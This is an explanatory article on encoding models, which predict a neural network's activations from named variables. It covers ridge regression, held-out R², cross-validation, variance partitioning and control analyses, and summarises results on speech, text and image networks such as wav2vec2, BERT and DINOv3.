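# Predicting hidden activations from world variables: how encoding models test what AI systems represent

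## What does it mean to predict a network's activations from a variable in the world?

An encoding model is a fitted function that predicts the activity inside a neural network from something outside it, such as the position of an animal in a box, the size of a number in a sentence, or the identity of a person speaking. Neuroscientists developed the method to study brains, and researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language and speech systems. Researchers usually study these networks in the opposite direction, by trying to work out the outside quantity from the activity. Both directions measure how closely the activity and the quantity are related, but they often give different results, and a network can score perfectly in one direction and close to zero in the other.

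### Units, layers and tuning curves

An artificial neural network is made of simple units arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a nonlinear function and passes on the result, which is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of a whole layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) examines networks including wav2vec2, a speech network with twelve main layers of 768 activations each. Each 25-millisecond frame of audio therefore yields twelve vectors of 768 numbers. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what each activation should represent.

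The experimenter starts by choosing a candidate variable, a quantity that they suspect the activations track, such as the pitch of a voice or the name of the speaker. It can be a number, a category, or several numbers, like the two coordinates of a place. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, also require that the variable's definition not depend on the network under study.

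The simplest picture of how a unit relates to a variable is a tuning curve. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines a neuron's tuning curve as a plot of its average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge or the direction of the wind. For an artificial unit, activation replaces firing rate. Suppose a unit in a language network has an average activation near 0 for sentences that mention numbers below 20, which rises to 3 for numbers around 50 and falls back to 0 by 80. Plotting those averages against the number gives a bell-shaped tuning curve that peaks at 50. This curve alone can't always identify the number, because an activation of 1.5 fits one number below 50 and another above it. Several units with peaks in different places can remove the ambiguity. The cricket, for example, has four wind-sensitive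 neurons whose tuning curves have nearly the same shape but peak 90 degrees apart.

A tuning curve shows a unit's average activation at each value of a variable. Many different sentences mention the number 50, for example, and the unit's activation varies among them. Butts and Goldman attribute such variation in neurons partly to intrinsic noise and partly to aspects of the stimulus that the plotted property leaves out. An artificial network with fixed weights and no random element always gives the same activation for the same input, so its variation around the curve comes entirely from other properties of the inputs. An encoding model with a single candidate variable amounts to one tuning curve per unit, fitted on some inputs and then used to predict the activations for others.

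### Decoding and encoding

A decoding probe is a fitted function that predicts the candidate variable from the activations, and an encoding model predicts the activations from the candidate variable. According to Ivanova and colleagues, a decoding probe shows whether the variable can be predicted from the activations, whatever else they may contain, while an encoding model shows how much of the variation in the activations the variable accounts for, either in one unit or across a layer.

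A decoding probe pools many units, which makes it sensitive but also makes it hard to draw conclusions about any one of them. Suppose one unit's activation equals the variable plus some unrelated fluctuation, and a neighbouring unit's activation equals that fluctuation alone. Subtracting the neighbour's activation from the first unit's gives the variable exactly, so a good decoding probe will put a large weight on the neighbour even though the neighbour has no tuning to the variable. An encoding model fitted to the neighbour would explain none of its variance. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe this effect in brain recordings and warn against reading a decoder's weights as a map of where the information is. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, make the more general point that a linear decoder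 does not show how information is spread over a population or how single cells are tuned.

Researchers can score both decoding and encoding by explained variance, written R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that does no better than always giving the average. In decoding, R² measures how much of the candidate variable's variance is explained, while in encoding it measures how much of the activations' total variance is explained, including variance unrelated to the variable.

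### Two cases in which the scores part

Suppose a layer has 50 units with equal variance. One unit's activation exactly equals a variable *s*, and the other 49 vary independently of *s* and of each other. A decoding probe can recover *s* with an R² of 1 by copying the informative unit and ignoring the rest. An encoding model that receives *s* predicts the informative unit exactly, but for each of the other 49 it can do no better than predicting the mean. It therefore explains one fiftieth of the layer's variance, an R² of 0.02.

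The same result holds when *s* does not have a unit to itself. If we rotate the layer's axes so that every unit carries a little of *s* mixed with a lot of other material, *s* can no longer be recovered from any single unit. A suitably weighted sum of all 50 units still recovers it without error, and the encoding score for the whole layer is still 0.02. In the general case, *s* fills one noiseless direction in activation space, and that direction holds 2% of the variance.

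A layer of a trained network can contain information about a variable even when that variable accounts for almost none of the layer's variance. Shen and colleagues studied the upper layers of a version of wav2vec2 that had been trained further to tell speakers apart. A decoding probe could still identify the speech sound in a frame, scoring well above a baseline that always guessed the most common sound. Yet removing the phonetic features from an encoding model that also contained the speaker's identity and the acoustics barely worsened its prediction of those layers. A low encoding score is therefore no evidence that a layer lacks the variable. It also does not show that the network makes no use of the variable, since a small part of the variance may still matter to the output.

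The opposite result can occur when every unit's activation in the layer is proportional to *s*². Suppose *s* takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and one unit's activation is *s*² while another's is three times *s*². An encoding model flexible enough to fit a curve predicts 4 for the first unit when *s* is −2 or 2, and 1 when *s* is −1 or 1. It fits the same pattern for every other unit, scaled by that unit's multiplier, so it predicts every activation exactly and scores 1.

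No decoding probe can undo the squaring. When the activations correspond to *s*² = 4, the true value is as often −2 as 2, so the guess with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint, 0. The best guess is also 0 when *s*² = 1. The probe therefore outputs 0, the average of *s*, for every input, and its R² is 0. Adding more units would not help, because they all have the same symmetrical tuning curve. The cricket's neurons avoid this problem only because their tuning curves peak in different places.

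These activations still carry information about *s*. They determine its absolute value exactly, so a probe trained to predict that value would score 1, but they don't determine its sign. Similarly, a unit that tracked an animal's distance from the middle of a corridor would show how far the animal was from the middle but not which side it was on. A straight line fitted to these activations has a slope of zero, because the rise on the right cancels the rise on the left. A researcher who used only linear models would therefore score 0 when predicting either the activations from *s* or *s* from the activations, even though *s* determines the activations exactly.

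Either score can be high while the other is near zero, so the choice between them depends on the question. If the goal is to show that a set of responses contains some information about a variable, Kriegeskorte and Douglas regard the direction of the model as a technical choice that can be made for statistical convenience. Comparing variables is harder with decoding. Scores for a speaker's identity and for a speech sound have different denominators, and some variables are easier to guess than others, so the variable with the higher score may not be the one that shapes the layer more. Two encoding models of the same layer share a denominator, and Ivanova and colleagues recommend encoding for such comparisons. They also caution about the size of the feature sets, since a list of every letter in every word of a sentence would almost certainly predict the layer better than a set of grammatical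 labels, but would explain very little about the network.

### From receptive fields to artificial networks

The method began with single neurons. Around 1960, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that cells in the primary visual cortex have receptive fields tuned to particular features of an image, some to local orientation, others to motion and length as well. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* traces encoding models of brain images back to this work. An experimenter can show a cell a bar of light at every orientation, but not every possible picture or sound, so physiologists turned to rich, often random stimuli and estimated from the recorded responses a function that maps stimulus to response. In its simplest form, the function is a set of weights, one for each point of the stimulus at each recent moment, and the predicted response is the weighted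 sum. The weights serve as an estimate of the cell's receptive field. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* (Meyer, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) reviews this form and its many elaborations.

Brain imaging researchers adopted the idea with a coarser unit of measurement. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes a procedure in which the researcher first represents the stimulus as a set of features, such as the amount of motion in each part of a film or the kinds of object in each scene. The researcher then fits a separate regression from those features to each voxel, and a typical data set has about 100,000 voxels. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris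 and colleagues (2008) used encoding models for decoding. They first fitted receptive-field models, then used them to identify natural photographs from brain activity. Earlier attempts to read images from brain activity had relied on previous recordings of responses to the same pictures or categories.

Several groups brought probing to artificial networks around 2016, but they mainly used decoding. Ivanova and colleagues surveyed the practice in 2021, found that the vast majority of probes were decoders, and proposed encoders as an alternative that neuroscientists already knew well. Shen and colleagues built an encoder for speech and text networks and called it an "encoding probe".

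An imperfect prediction score means something different for an artificial network than for a brain. A voxel's response varies even when the same film clip plays twice, and no model of the clip can predict that variation. When brain researchers have responses to repeated presentations, they estimate the most variance any model of the clip could explain and judge their own model against that. An artificial network without randomness always responds the same way to the same input, so all of its variance can in principle be explained. Whatever an encoding model fails to predict must depend on something in the input that the candidate variables leave out, or on a relation too complex for the fitted function to capture.

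The term "encoding model" has another very common use that also involves artificial networks and is easily confused with the one here. A neuroscientist shows a photograph to a person in a scanner, gives the same photograph to an artificial network, and uses the activations of one of the network's layers to predict the person's brain activity. Nakai, Constant-Varlet and Prado (2024) review such work in *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience*. One study they describe found that a network trained to categorise objects predicted responses in the human visual cortex, and that its shallower layers corresponded to the earlier visual areas. A high prediction score in this kind of study shows a likeness between brain and network, but doesn't show which properties of the photograph drive either of them. The method discussed here instead predicts the network's own activations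 from a variable that a person can name, and it doesn't require brain data.

### Why the score must come from held-out data

A model can fit its training data even when the variable has no relation to the activations. Suppose a unit's activation is unrelated to position in a corridor, and we record it once at each of 100 positions. A tuning curve that can take any value at any position will pass through all 100 points, giving an R² of 1. If we then record the unit for 100 new inputs, one at each of the same positions, the curve's errors combine the chance variation in the old and new recordings. The average squared error is therefore about twice the unit's variance, and R² falls to about −1. Always predicting the average would have scored close to 0.

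This is overfitting, and the risk grows with the number of features in the model, which can run to thousands in brain imaging. Dupré la Tour and colleagues insist on comparing predictions with responses on a separate test set that was not used in the fitting. Meyer and colleagues give another reason to test on new data, which applies whatever the model's size. The usual statistical guarantees for a fitting method assume that the data come from a model of the assumed form, an assumption that real neurons never meet. In practice, they therefore judge a fitted model by how well it predicts a new response.

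An encoding model of a network without randomness has to be tested on new inputs, because the network returns the same activations each time it receives the same input. In brain research, the test data can also be new recordings of responses to old stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a decoder that tells cats from dogs. If it were trained on a set of photographs and tested on new recordings of responses to the same photographs, it would succeed even with signals from the retina, which doesn't sort animals by species but responds differently to any two pictures. Testing whether the activity separates the categories requires pictures of other cats and dogs. They apply the same rule to encoding models, whose test results can support claims only about the population of inputs from which the test examples came.

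## How is the prediction fitted and scored?

A researcher might have several thousand sentences that each mention one number between 0 and 100, and want to predict the activations of all 768 units in a layer of a language network from that number alone. The researcher sets some of the sentences aside, fits one tuning curve per unit on the rest, and measures how closely the curves match the activations that the held-out sentences produce.

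### From a variable to basis functions

A straight line can't rise to a peak at 50 and fall again, so the raw number is a poor predictor for a unit with a bell-shaped tuning curve. Researchers usually replace the number with the values of several fixed curves, called basis functions, and predict the activation as a weighted sum of those values. Suppose the basis consists of eleven triangular bumps centred at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, each falling to zero at the centres of its neighbours. The number 47 becomes a list of eleven values: 0.3 for the bump at 40, 0.7 for the bump at 50, and 0 for the rest. If a unit has a weight of 2 on the bump at 40 and 3 on the bump at 50, its predicted activation for 47 is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.7. The weights are the heights of the predicted tuning curve at the eleven centres. Wider bumps would give a smoother curve.

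Other variables need other codings. An angle usually becomes a sine and a cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together. A category such as a speaker's identity becomes one column per speaker, with a 1 for the person talking and 0 for everyone else. The choice of coding can change the result. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) predicted the activations of image networks from facts about each picture, such as an object's position and size. They compared trained networks with untrained ones in six pairings of network and image set, and coded the facts in three ways. In four pairings the same network scored higher under every coding, while in the other two, which network scored higher depended on the coding. Shen and colleagues similarly found that, in speech networks, a list of probabilities for every possible speech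 sound explained more of the activations than a coding that marked only the most likely sound.

With a basis, the predicted activation can be any function of the number that a weighted sum of the bumps can produce, but it is still linear in the basis values. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason why brain researchers keep this last step linear. A sufficiently flexible regression can identify the objects in a picture from its pixels. It could therefore use pixels to predict activity in a brain area that tracks objects, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the area tracks pixels.

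### Ridge regression

Let X be a table with one row per fitting sentence and one column per basis function, y the list of one unit's activations for those sentences, and w the weights. Ordinary least squares chooses the w that makes the squared error as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The fit minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix to invert is the same for every unit at a given λ, so fitting 768 units takes little more computation than fitting one. Researchers normally subtract each unit's average activation before fitting, so a very large λ flattens the predicted curve to that average.

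The penalty has the largest effect on numbers that occur in few sentences. Suppose every number in the sentences falls exactly on a bump's centre, so that each weight depends only on the sentences containing the number at that centre. Least squares sets the weight to the average activation in those sentences, measured from the unit's overall average. Ridge regression multiplies that average by k/(k + λ), where k is the number of such sentences. With λ = 10, the weight is 95% of its least-squares value for a number that occurs 200 times, and 17% for one that occurs twice. The smaller weight reduces the error if those two sentences produced high activations for some unrelated reason, as they might have.

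Ridge regression also makes the weights more stable when predictors overlap. If two columns are almost identical, weights of 100 and −99 give nearly the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5, and a tiny change in the data can move the least-squares solution from one pair to the other. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 19,801 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so it yields the even split.

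Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, point out that minimising the ridge objective is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around zero, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. This assumption is part of the hypothesis under test. Two sets of basis functions that can build the same curves make identical predictions without a penalty, but can make different ones with it. For example, making one bump ten times taller allows its weight to be ten times smaller for the same curve, which cuts its penalty a hundredfold. A good score can't show that the chosen basis is the right one, because other bases, with suitable scaling, would have predicted exactly the same activations.

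Models that combine several kinds of variable often need more than one penalty. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* notes that sets of features differ in their units, number of columns, correlations and predictive power, and so need different amounts of shrinkage. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own λ. The number of combinations to search grows quickly, with nine values for each of four sets already giving 6,561, so Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues developed faster search methods. They also found that banded ridge regression gives a very large penalty to a set that predicts nothing or duplicates another, which effectively discards it.

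### Choosing the penalty

If the penalty λ is too small, the model fits chance patterns in the fitting data, and if it is too large, it flattens real tuning. The researcher therefore has to try several values and see which predicts best on sentences that are in neither the fitting data nor the held-out data. If the researcher tried nine penalties on the held-out data and reported the best result, the score would tend to be too high because the same data would have been used to choose λ.

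To choose λ without using the held-out sentences, the researcher divides the fitting data again. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the fitting data into five parts, fits the model on four of them with a given λ, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The researcher then picks the λ with the best average score, refits the model with it on all the fitting data, and only then tests the model on the held-out sentences. Shen and colleagues searched nine values of λ this way, from 0.001 to 100,000, each ten times the previous one.

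The procedure is called nested cross-validation when the held-out set also rotates. *Neural encoding of biomechanically (im)possible human movements in occipitotemporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, used three outer rounds. In each round, the researchers kept 40 stimuli for testing and 80 for fitting. They split the 80 four times into 60 for fitting weights and 20 for choosing penalties. They never tested a model on stimuli they had used to choose its penalty.

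A fixed penalty can distort comparisons, as Kutluozen and colleagues found with their decoding probes. Untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less total variance in their activations than trained ones. A probe needs large weights to read a variable from such small activations, and a penalty fixed at 1 shrank those weights. For an untrained version of DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels, the probe scored an R² of 0.33 with the fixed penalty and 0.66 with a cross-validated one. The trained network's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The encoding scores for the same network changed by at most 0.0042. In an encoding model the activations are the output, so making them ten times smaller makes the fitted weights ten times smaller and leaves R² unchanged.

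### Held-out R² and why it can be negative

For one unit, the held-out score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the activation for a held-out sentence, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the unit's average over the held-out sentences. Some researchers report the same quantity as unexplained variance, which is 1 − R².

When least squares includes a constant term, R² can't be below zero on the fitting data, because the method minimizes squared error and predicting the average is always possible. On new data, R² can be negative and has no lower limit. Suppose three held-out activations are −1, 0 and 1, and the predictions are 1, 0 and −1. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

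A negative score often means overfitting, but it can also mean that the predictions are on the wrong scale. If the model predicts −10, 0 and 10 for those same three activations, the order and proportions are right and the correlation is 1, but R² is −80 because each prediction is ten times the actual activation. Kutluozen and colleagues found a similar problem when they fitted decoding probes to scenes drawn in one style and tested them on scenes in another. The scale of the activations differed between the styles, and R² fell as low as −58.8. After they rescaled the probe's output using half of the scenes in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

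Correlation ignores such errors of scale, so Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe it as an alternative score. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether a tuning curve has the right shape. R² is stricter because the model must also predict how strongly the unit responds. It is also better suited than correlation to subtracting one model's explained variance from another's.

### One score per unit or one score for the layer

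The formula gives 768 scores for the layer in the example, and there are two common ways to reduce them to one. The simpler is to average them. The other is to add up the squared errors of all the units, add up the units' squared deviations from their own averages, and divide one total by the other. Kutluozen and colleagues use this pooled score for networks, and Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte use it for voxels.

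The pooled score averages the units' scores, weighted by variance, so a few high-variance units can dominate it. Suppose a layer has 100 units, one with a variance of 99 and the others with a variance of 1 each. If the encoding model explains 80% of the variance in every unit except the large one, and none in that one, the plain average is 0.79 and the pooled score is 0.40. If it explains 80% of the variance in the large unit and none in the others, the plain average is 0.008, but the pooled score is still 0.40. The pooled score alone therefore can't distinguish a variable that predicts nearly every unit from one that predicts a single unit.

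Scaling every unit to the same variance before fitting makes the pooled score equal to the plain average. Kutluozen and colleagues did this for DINOv3 and found the result essentially unchanged, so it wasn't due to a few high-variance units. But scaling changes what the score measures, since later layers receive the activations at their original size. The unscaled pooled score also doesn't depend on which axes describe the layer. Rotating the activations moves variance between units and changes the plain average, but the total error and total variance stay the same.

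### The ceiling

An R² of 0.20 might be a poor result or close to the best possible. Brain researchers judge a score against the noise ceiling, the share of a response's variance that recurs when they repeat a stimulus. A network without randomness responds identically each time, so that share is 1, which is the right ceiling for an encoding model that receives the entire input.

A model that receives only the number has a much lower maximum R². It must make the same prediction for every sentence that mentions 50, and its best prediction is their average activation. Everything else in the input therefore acts as noise for this variable, even though none of it is random. The maximum R² is the variance of those averages across numbers divided by the unit's total variance.

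To estimate the ceiling, the highest R² that any function of the number could achieve, the researcher repeats each number in many contexts. Suppose we draw 20 sentences at random for each number, and a unit's variance among sentences with the same number is 3. Averaging over 20 sentences reduces that variance to 3/20 = 0.15. If the observed averages have a variance of 1.15 across numbers, about 1.00 of it comes from real differences between the numbers. The ceiling is then 1.00/(1.00 + 3) = 0.25, and a model with a held-out R² of 0.20 has reached 80% of it. However, if large numbers appear mostly in sentences about money, the averages will differ between numbers partly because of the money, which inflates both the ceiling and the model's score.

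Kutluozen and colleagues derived another ceiling, which applies to a whole layer and needs no repeats. The predictions of a linear model with r independent predictors can vary along at most r directions in activation space. Its pooled R² therefore can't exceed the share of variance in the r directions where the layer varies most, known as its leading principal components. A single variable can't score higher than the largest component's share, even if it has a direction to itself. The researchers predicted a summary vector in DINOv3 from twelve coordinates for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The top twelve components held 0.609 of the variance and the linear model explained 0.212, about 35% of the limit. In an untrained copy of the network, the figure was 5%. Real variables are unlikely to line up exactly with the leading components, so models usually can't reach this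 limit.

### Unique and shared variance

Candidate variables tend to be correlated. For example, longer words are rarer, and a speaker's identity is related to the pitch of their voice. When two variables both predict a layer, the researcher needs to know how much each one improves on the prediction from the other alone. Variance partitioning measures this by fitting three models, one with each variable alone and one with both.

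Suppose a model using variable A alone has a held-out R² of 0.40, one using B alone has 0.55, and one using both has 0.60. Adding A to the model that already contains B raises the score from 0.55 to 0.60, so the unique variance of A is 0.05. Adding B to the model that contains A raises it from 0.40 to 0.60, so the unique variance of B is 0.20. The remaining 0.35 (0.60 − 0.05 − 0.20) is shared, meaning either variable can predict it. For that shared portion, we can't tell from the data whether the network tracks A, B or a common cause of both.

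Two nearly identical variables can each have almost no unique variance. If A and B each score 0.50 alone and 0.51 together, each has a unique variance of 0.01 and they share 0.49. A researcher who removed one variable at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would lose everything the model explained. This is why Shen and colleagues also removed feature sets in pairs.

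A variable with a known effect can seem to add almost nothing to a prediction when other predictors carry the same information. In *Recurrent interactions can explain the variance in single trial responses*, Kotekal and MacLean (2020) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice that watched moving stripes and could run on a treadmill. They predicted each neuron's activity from the stimulus, the running speed and the activity of other neurons that tended to fire with it, then dropped one term at a time and refitted the model on the same data. Dropping running speed lowered the median test error by 0.01%, even though the recorded neurons as a whole were more active when the mice ran. The other neurons' activity probably carried most of the information that running speed could add. There were also large differences between neurons that the median doesn't show. Dropping the stimulus raised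 the median error by only 0.20%, but in the most affected neurons, the error rose by about 30% while the stripes were on the screen.

Kotekal and MacLean judged the terms by prediction error rather than by the fitted weights, because a weight depends on which variables the model leaves out. The weight on running speed was negative for many of the neurons they recorded, even though running is well known to change how strongly such neurons fire and had raised activity in the same recordings.

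Shared variance can be negative. Suppose a unit tracks how many words have passed since the sentence began, A is the sentence's starting position in the document, and B is the current word's position in the document. If the sentence's starting position and the word's position within the sentence are independent and have equal variance, A alone explains none of the unit's variance and B alone explains half. Together they explain all of it, because B − A is exactly what the unit tracks. The shared variance is then 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Sampling error can also push a small unique variance below zero on held-out data, where adding a useless variable may make the predictions slightly worse.

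A variable's unique contribution depends on how much detail the researcher uses to describe it. Shen and colleagues represented each word by 100 numbers and measured how much the explained variance fell when they left those numbers out. When they compressed the 100 numbers to 25, the same number as in their acoustic set, the words' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. With 10 numbers, it fell to about 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of the same features across networks more than rankings of different features within one network.

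Partitioning gets unwieldy as the number of feature sets grows, because every combination of sets has its own shared part. Three sets give seven parts, and ten sets give 1,023. For such cases, Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues recommend the product measure, which assigns a single figure to each set. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of sets, but it doesn't separate what a set adds alone from what it shares with others.

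### Removing a variable or shuffling it

Removing a variable also removes its weights, so the smaller model is less complex as well as less informed. To avoid this, the researcher can shuffle the variable's values at random, so that each sentence gets the value from another sentence, and then refit the model. The refitted model has as many weights as the full one, but the shuffled columns carry no information about the sentence. Shen and colleagues ran both versions on two speech networks, and the scores closely matched in every layer. The losses they had measured by removal therefore came from the missing information and not from the smaller number of weights.

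Shuffling a variable in the held-out data without refitting measures how heavily the fitted model relies on that variable, rather than the variable's unique variance. Suppose two identical variables each predict a unit perfectly, and ridge regression gives each a weight of about 0.5. If we remove one and refit, the other takes over its weight and R² stays at 1, so the unique variance of each is zero. If we instead keep the weights and shuffle one variable, half of every prediction becomes random and R² drops to 0.5.

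### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

A small positive R² can arise by luck, especially when a researcher tests hundreds of units. A shuffle null estimates how large a score luck alone would produce. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a quick version, in which the researcher randomly reorders the held-out predictions, computes R² against the activations, and repeats this many times. The real score is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled scores. Most shuffled scores are below zero, because mismatched predictions do worse than predicting the mean activation every time. For example, predictions with a tenth of the activations' variance give shuffled scores of around −0.1.

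A slower version shuffles the candidate variable before fitting and repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty. This can also expose some mistakes, such as choosing λ on the held-out data, because the shuffled runs gain from the same mistake and the threshold rises. In either version, a 5% threshold for each unit would let about 38 of 768 units through by chance. The researcher should therefore correct for the number of units, for instance by comparing each real score with the highest score in the layer from each shuffle.

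If a score beats the shuffle null, chance is an unlikely explanation for the match between the variable and the activations, provided that the shuffling respects any grouping in the data, such as sentences from the same document. The match may still be tiny, because with enough sentences even an R² of 0.001 can be significant. A different variable may also be the real cause. If a unit tracks sentence length, and sentences with large numbers are longer, the number will predict the unit's activation. Shuffling the numbers also breaks their link with length, so the shuffled scores will be low and the real score will look convincing.

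The untrained-network control tests whether the match depends on training. The researcher builds the same network with random weights, feeds it the same inputs, and repeats the analysis with the same splits and a newly chosen penalty, ideally for several sets of random weights. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input. For example, an object on the left of a picture changes different pixels from one on the right, and some of that difference survives in almost any network. If the trained network scores no higher than the untrained one, the score is no evidence that training taught the network to track the variable.

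Kutluozen and colleagues predicted DINOv3's activations from the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The encoding R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for untrained versions. But on two sets of images that show a single object against a plain background, the untrained network scored much higher than the trained one. Position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the raw pixels of such images. An encoding model that predicted the pixels themselves reached an R² of 0.84 on one of these sets, compared with 0.17 on the drawn scenes. An untrained network whose activations stay close to its input therefore also scores high.

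In this situation the score can fall after training even though the network still carries the information. On one of the two image sets, a decoding probe recovered the variables with an R² of 0.42 from the trained network and 0.16 from the untrained one. Training made the variables easier to decode but reduced their share of the total variance, presumably because the trained network also responds to many other things. Even when the trained network scores higher on both encoding and decoding, comparing it with the untrained network doesn't show which variable it learned to track. For example, a network that has learned to respond to sentence length will outscore its untrained copy on any variable correlated with length.

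## How much of a layer's activity do known variables explain?

Researchers rarely know everything that a network's activations depend on. They list candidate variables, fit an encoding model to all of them at once, and measure how much variance it leaves unexplained. Shen and colleagues did this with an incomplete list for networks that process real speech and text. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a network on artificial sentences, so they knew every variable that generated the input.

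### Five sets of features for speech and text

Shen and colleagues used 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. For the speech networks, they sampled up to 15 frames from each utterance, excluding silent ones, for a total of about 230,000. For BERT, a network trained on written text, they sampled up to 10 words or word fragments from each utterance, for a total of about 180,000. They fitted their models on 80% of the examples and scored them on the other 20%.

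Five sets of features describe the speech frames. The acoustic set has 25 measurements of the sound at that moment, such as loudness, pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract. The phonetic set gives the probability of each speech sound, and the speaker set has one column per speaker. The syntactic set describes the word being spoken by its part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words, its depth in the sentence's syntax tree and its position in the sentence. This set also includes the depth of the whole tree and the number of words in the sentence. The lexical set represents the same word by 100 numbers from fastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. BERT takes text as input, so only the syntactic and lexical sets apply to it.

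The researchers fitted a ridge regression on all the sets, then refitted it with one set removed at a time. The resulting rise in unexplained variance (1 − R²) is the removed set's unique variance. They repeated the experiment with ten more random samples of frames and words. The 95% confidence intervals for the average differences were less than 0.002 wide, so the choice of frames had very little effect on the results.

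### A voice that is easy to identify but explains little

The base version of wav2vec2 learned from unlabelled audio. A decoding probe applied to its last layer identified the reader with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the individual readers) of 94.5%. Accuracy for the reader was 70.4% at layer 3 and fell to 45.7% at layer 6 before peaking at the last layer. Accuracy for speech sounds peaked at 70.3% at layer 9 and dropped to 46.3% by the last layer. One might conclude from these figures that the last layer mostly represents the voice.

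The encoding results don't support that conclusion. At every layer, removing the acoustic set raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker set did. Removing the phonetic set also raised it more than removing the speaker set. The network keeps enough information to tell the readers apart, but much more of its activity varies with the sound at each moment than with who is reading.

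Speaker identity could have a small unique variance because the acoustic features already contain it. To check, Shen and colleagues tried to identify the reader from the other features with a linear classifier. It was right 6.1% of the time with the acoustic set and 7.1% with the acoustic and phonetic sets together, against about 0.4% for always guessing the most common reader. The overlap with exact identity is therefore small. But a classifier that fails to pick out one reader among hundreds can still separate high voices from low ones. The acoustic set includes pitch, so pitch differences between readers may count as shared variance.

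Further training changes how much each set of variables explains. In a version of wav2vec2 tuned to transcribe speech, the speaker set contributed less than in the base version, and the phonetic set contributed more in the upper layers. In the version tuned to identify speakers, the full encoding model explained most of the variance in layers 9 to 12, but almost none when the speaker set was removed. Shen and colleagues conclude that these top layers encode speaker identity almost exclusively.

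That conclusion may hold only for voices the network was trained on, because the researchers drew their test frames from the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech they had used to tune it. They also tested a publicly available speaker-identification network tuned on a different collection, VoxCeleb, and its results on the LibriSpeech frames were much like those of the base version. They suggest that the unfamiliar recordings or a difference in the tuning procedure might explain this.

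### Grammar and vocabulary

Removing the lexical set reduced the activity the model explained more than removing the syntactic set did, in BERT, in the base version of wav2vec2 and in the version tuned for transcription. Removing the syntactic set also reduced it in every case, even though the lexical set remained. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the link between grammatical categories and particular words isn't the only reason researchers can decode syntax from these networks. Both sets contributed more in BERT than in the speech networks. Tuning wav2vec2 for transcription raised both contributions, although the full model explained less of the tuned network's activity.

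The researchers removed the syntactic set as a block, so it is harder to tell what it contributed. Linear models could predict almost none of the variation in a word's position or the length of its sentence from fastText word vectors (R² of 0.012 and 0.009). BERT's input includes an explicit code for each word's position, so position could explain some of BERT's activity independently of grammar.

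The part-of-speech labels may also add information about the words themselves. A linear classifier recovered the labels from the fastText vectors only 62.8% of the time. Some of the errors must come from words whose category changes with context, but others may come from information about a word that a linear model can't extract from its 100-number vector. If so, a richer description of vocabulary might have left less for the syntactic set to explain. The experiment shows that the syntactic set predicts something the vectors do not, but not that this is sentence structure. Removing position, part of speech and tree depth separately would help to tell these explanations apart.

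### How the number of columns affects a ranking

In the compression test by Shen and colleagues, the lexical set kept about 57% of its contribution when its word vectors were compressed from 100 numbers to 25, and 29% when they were compressed to 10. The compression orders the numbers by how much the word vectors vary along them. On average, the first 10 numbers add about 2.9 percentage points each, the next 15 about 1.9, and the last 75 about 0.6. Even the last numbers add something, so longer word vectors might have explained more.

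This makes the ranking of vocabulary above grammar uncertain. If the syntactic set contributed 70% as much as the full lexical set, it would rank second against 100 lexical numbers and first against 25. Cutting the lexical set to match another set's size isn't a neutral correction either, because the discarded numbers contain real information about the words. The ranking applies to these two descriptions of grammar and vocabulary, and others could reverse it.

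We can be more confident that speaker identity ranks low. The most common reader accounts for about 0.4% of the frames, so there must be at least about 250 readers. The speaker set therefore has at least ten times as many columns as the acoustic set, yet it contributes less in the base network. Shen and colleagues used a shuffling control to confirm that extra columns only help if they contain relevant information. They did this for the speaker, phonetic and acoustic sets, in both the base network and the speaker-tuned one.

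The number of columns also can't explain why transcription training reduces the speaker set's contribution, because the set has the same columns in both networks.

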